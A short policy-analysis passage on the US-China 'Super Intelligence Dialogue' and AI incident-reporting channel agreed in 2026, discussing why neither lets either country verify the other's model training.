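When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages do not mention verification, inspections or limits on training.

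By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the US-China AI dialogue as established. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could give their experts some experience of working together, but it would not let either country check what the other has trained.

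The incident channel would not do so either, because each government would decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Such requirements would at least create a domestic reporting system that a later agreement could extend, which is close to the incomplete first step Baker recommended. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows.
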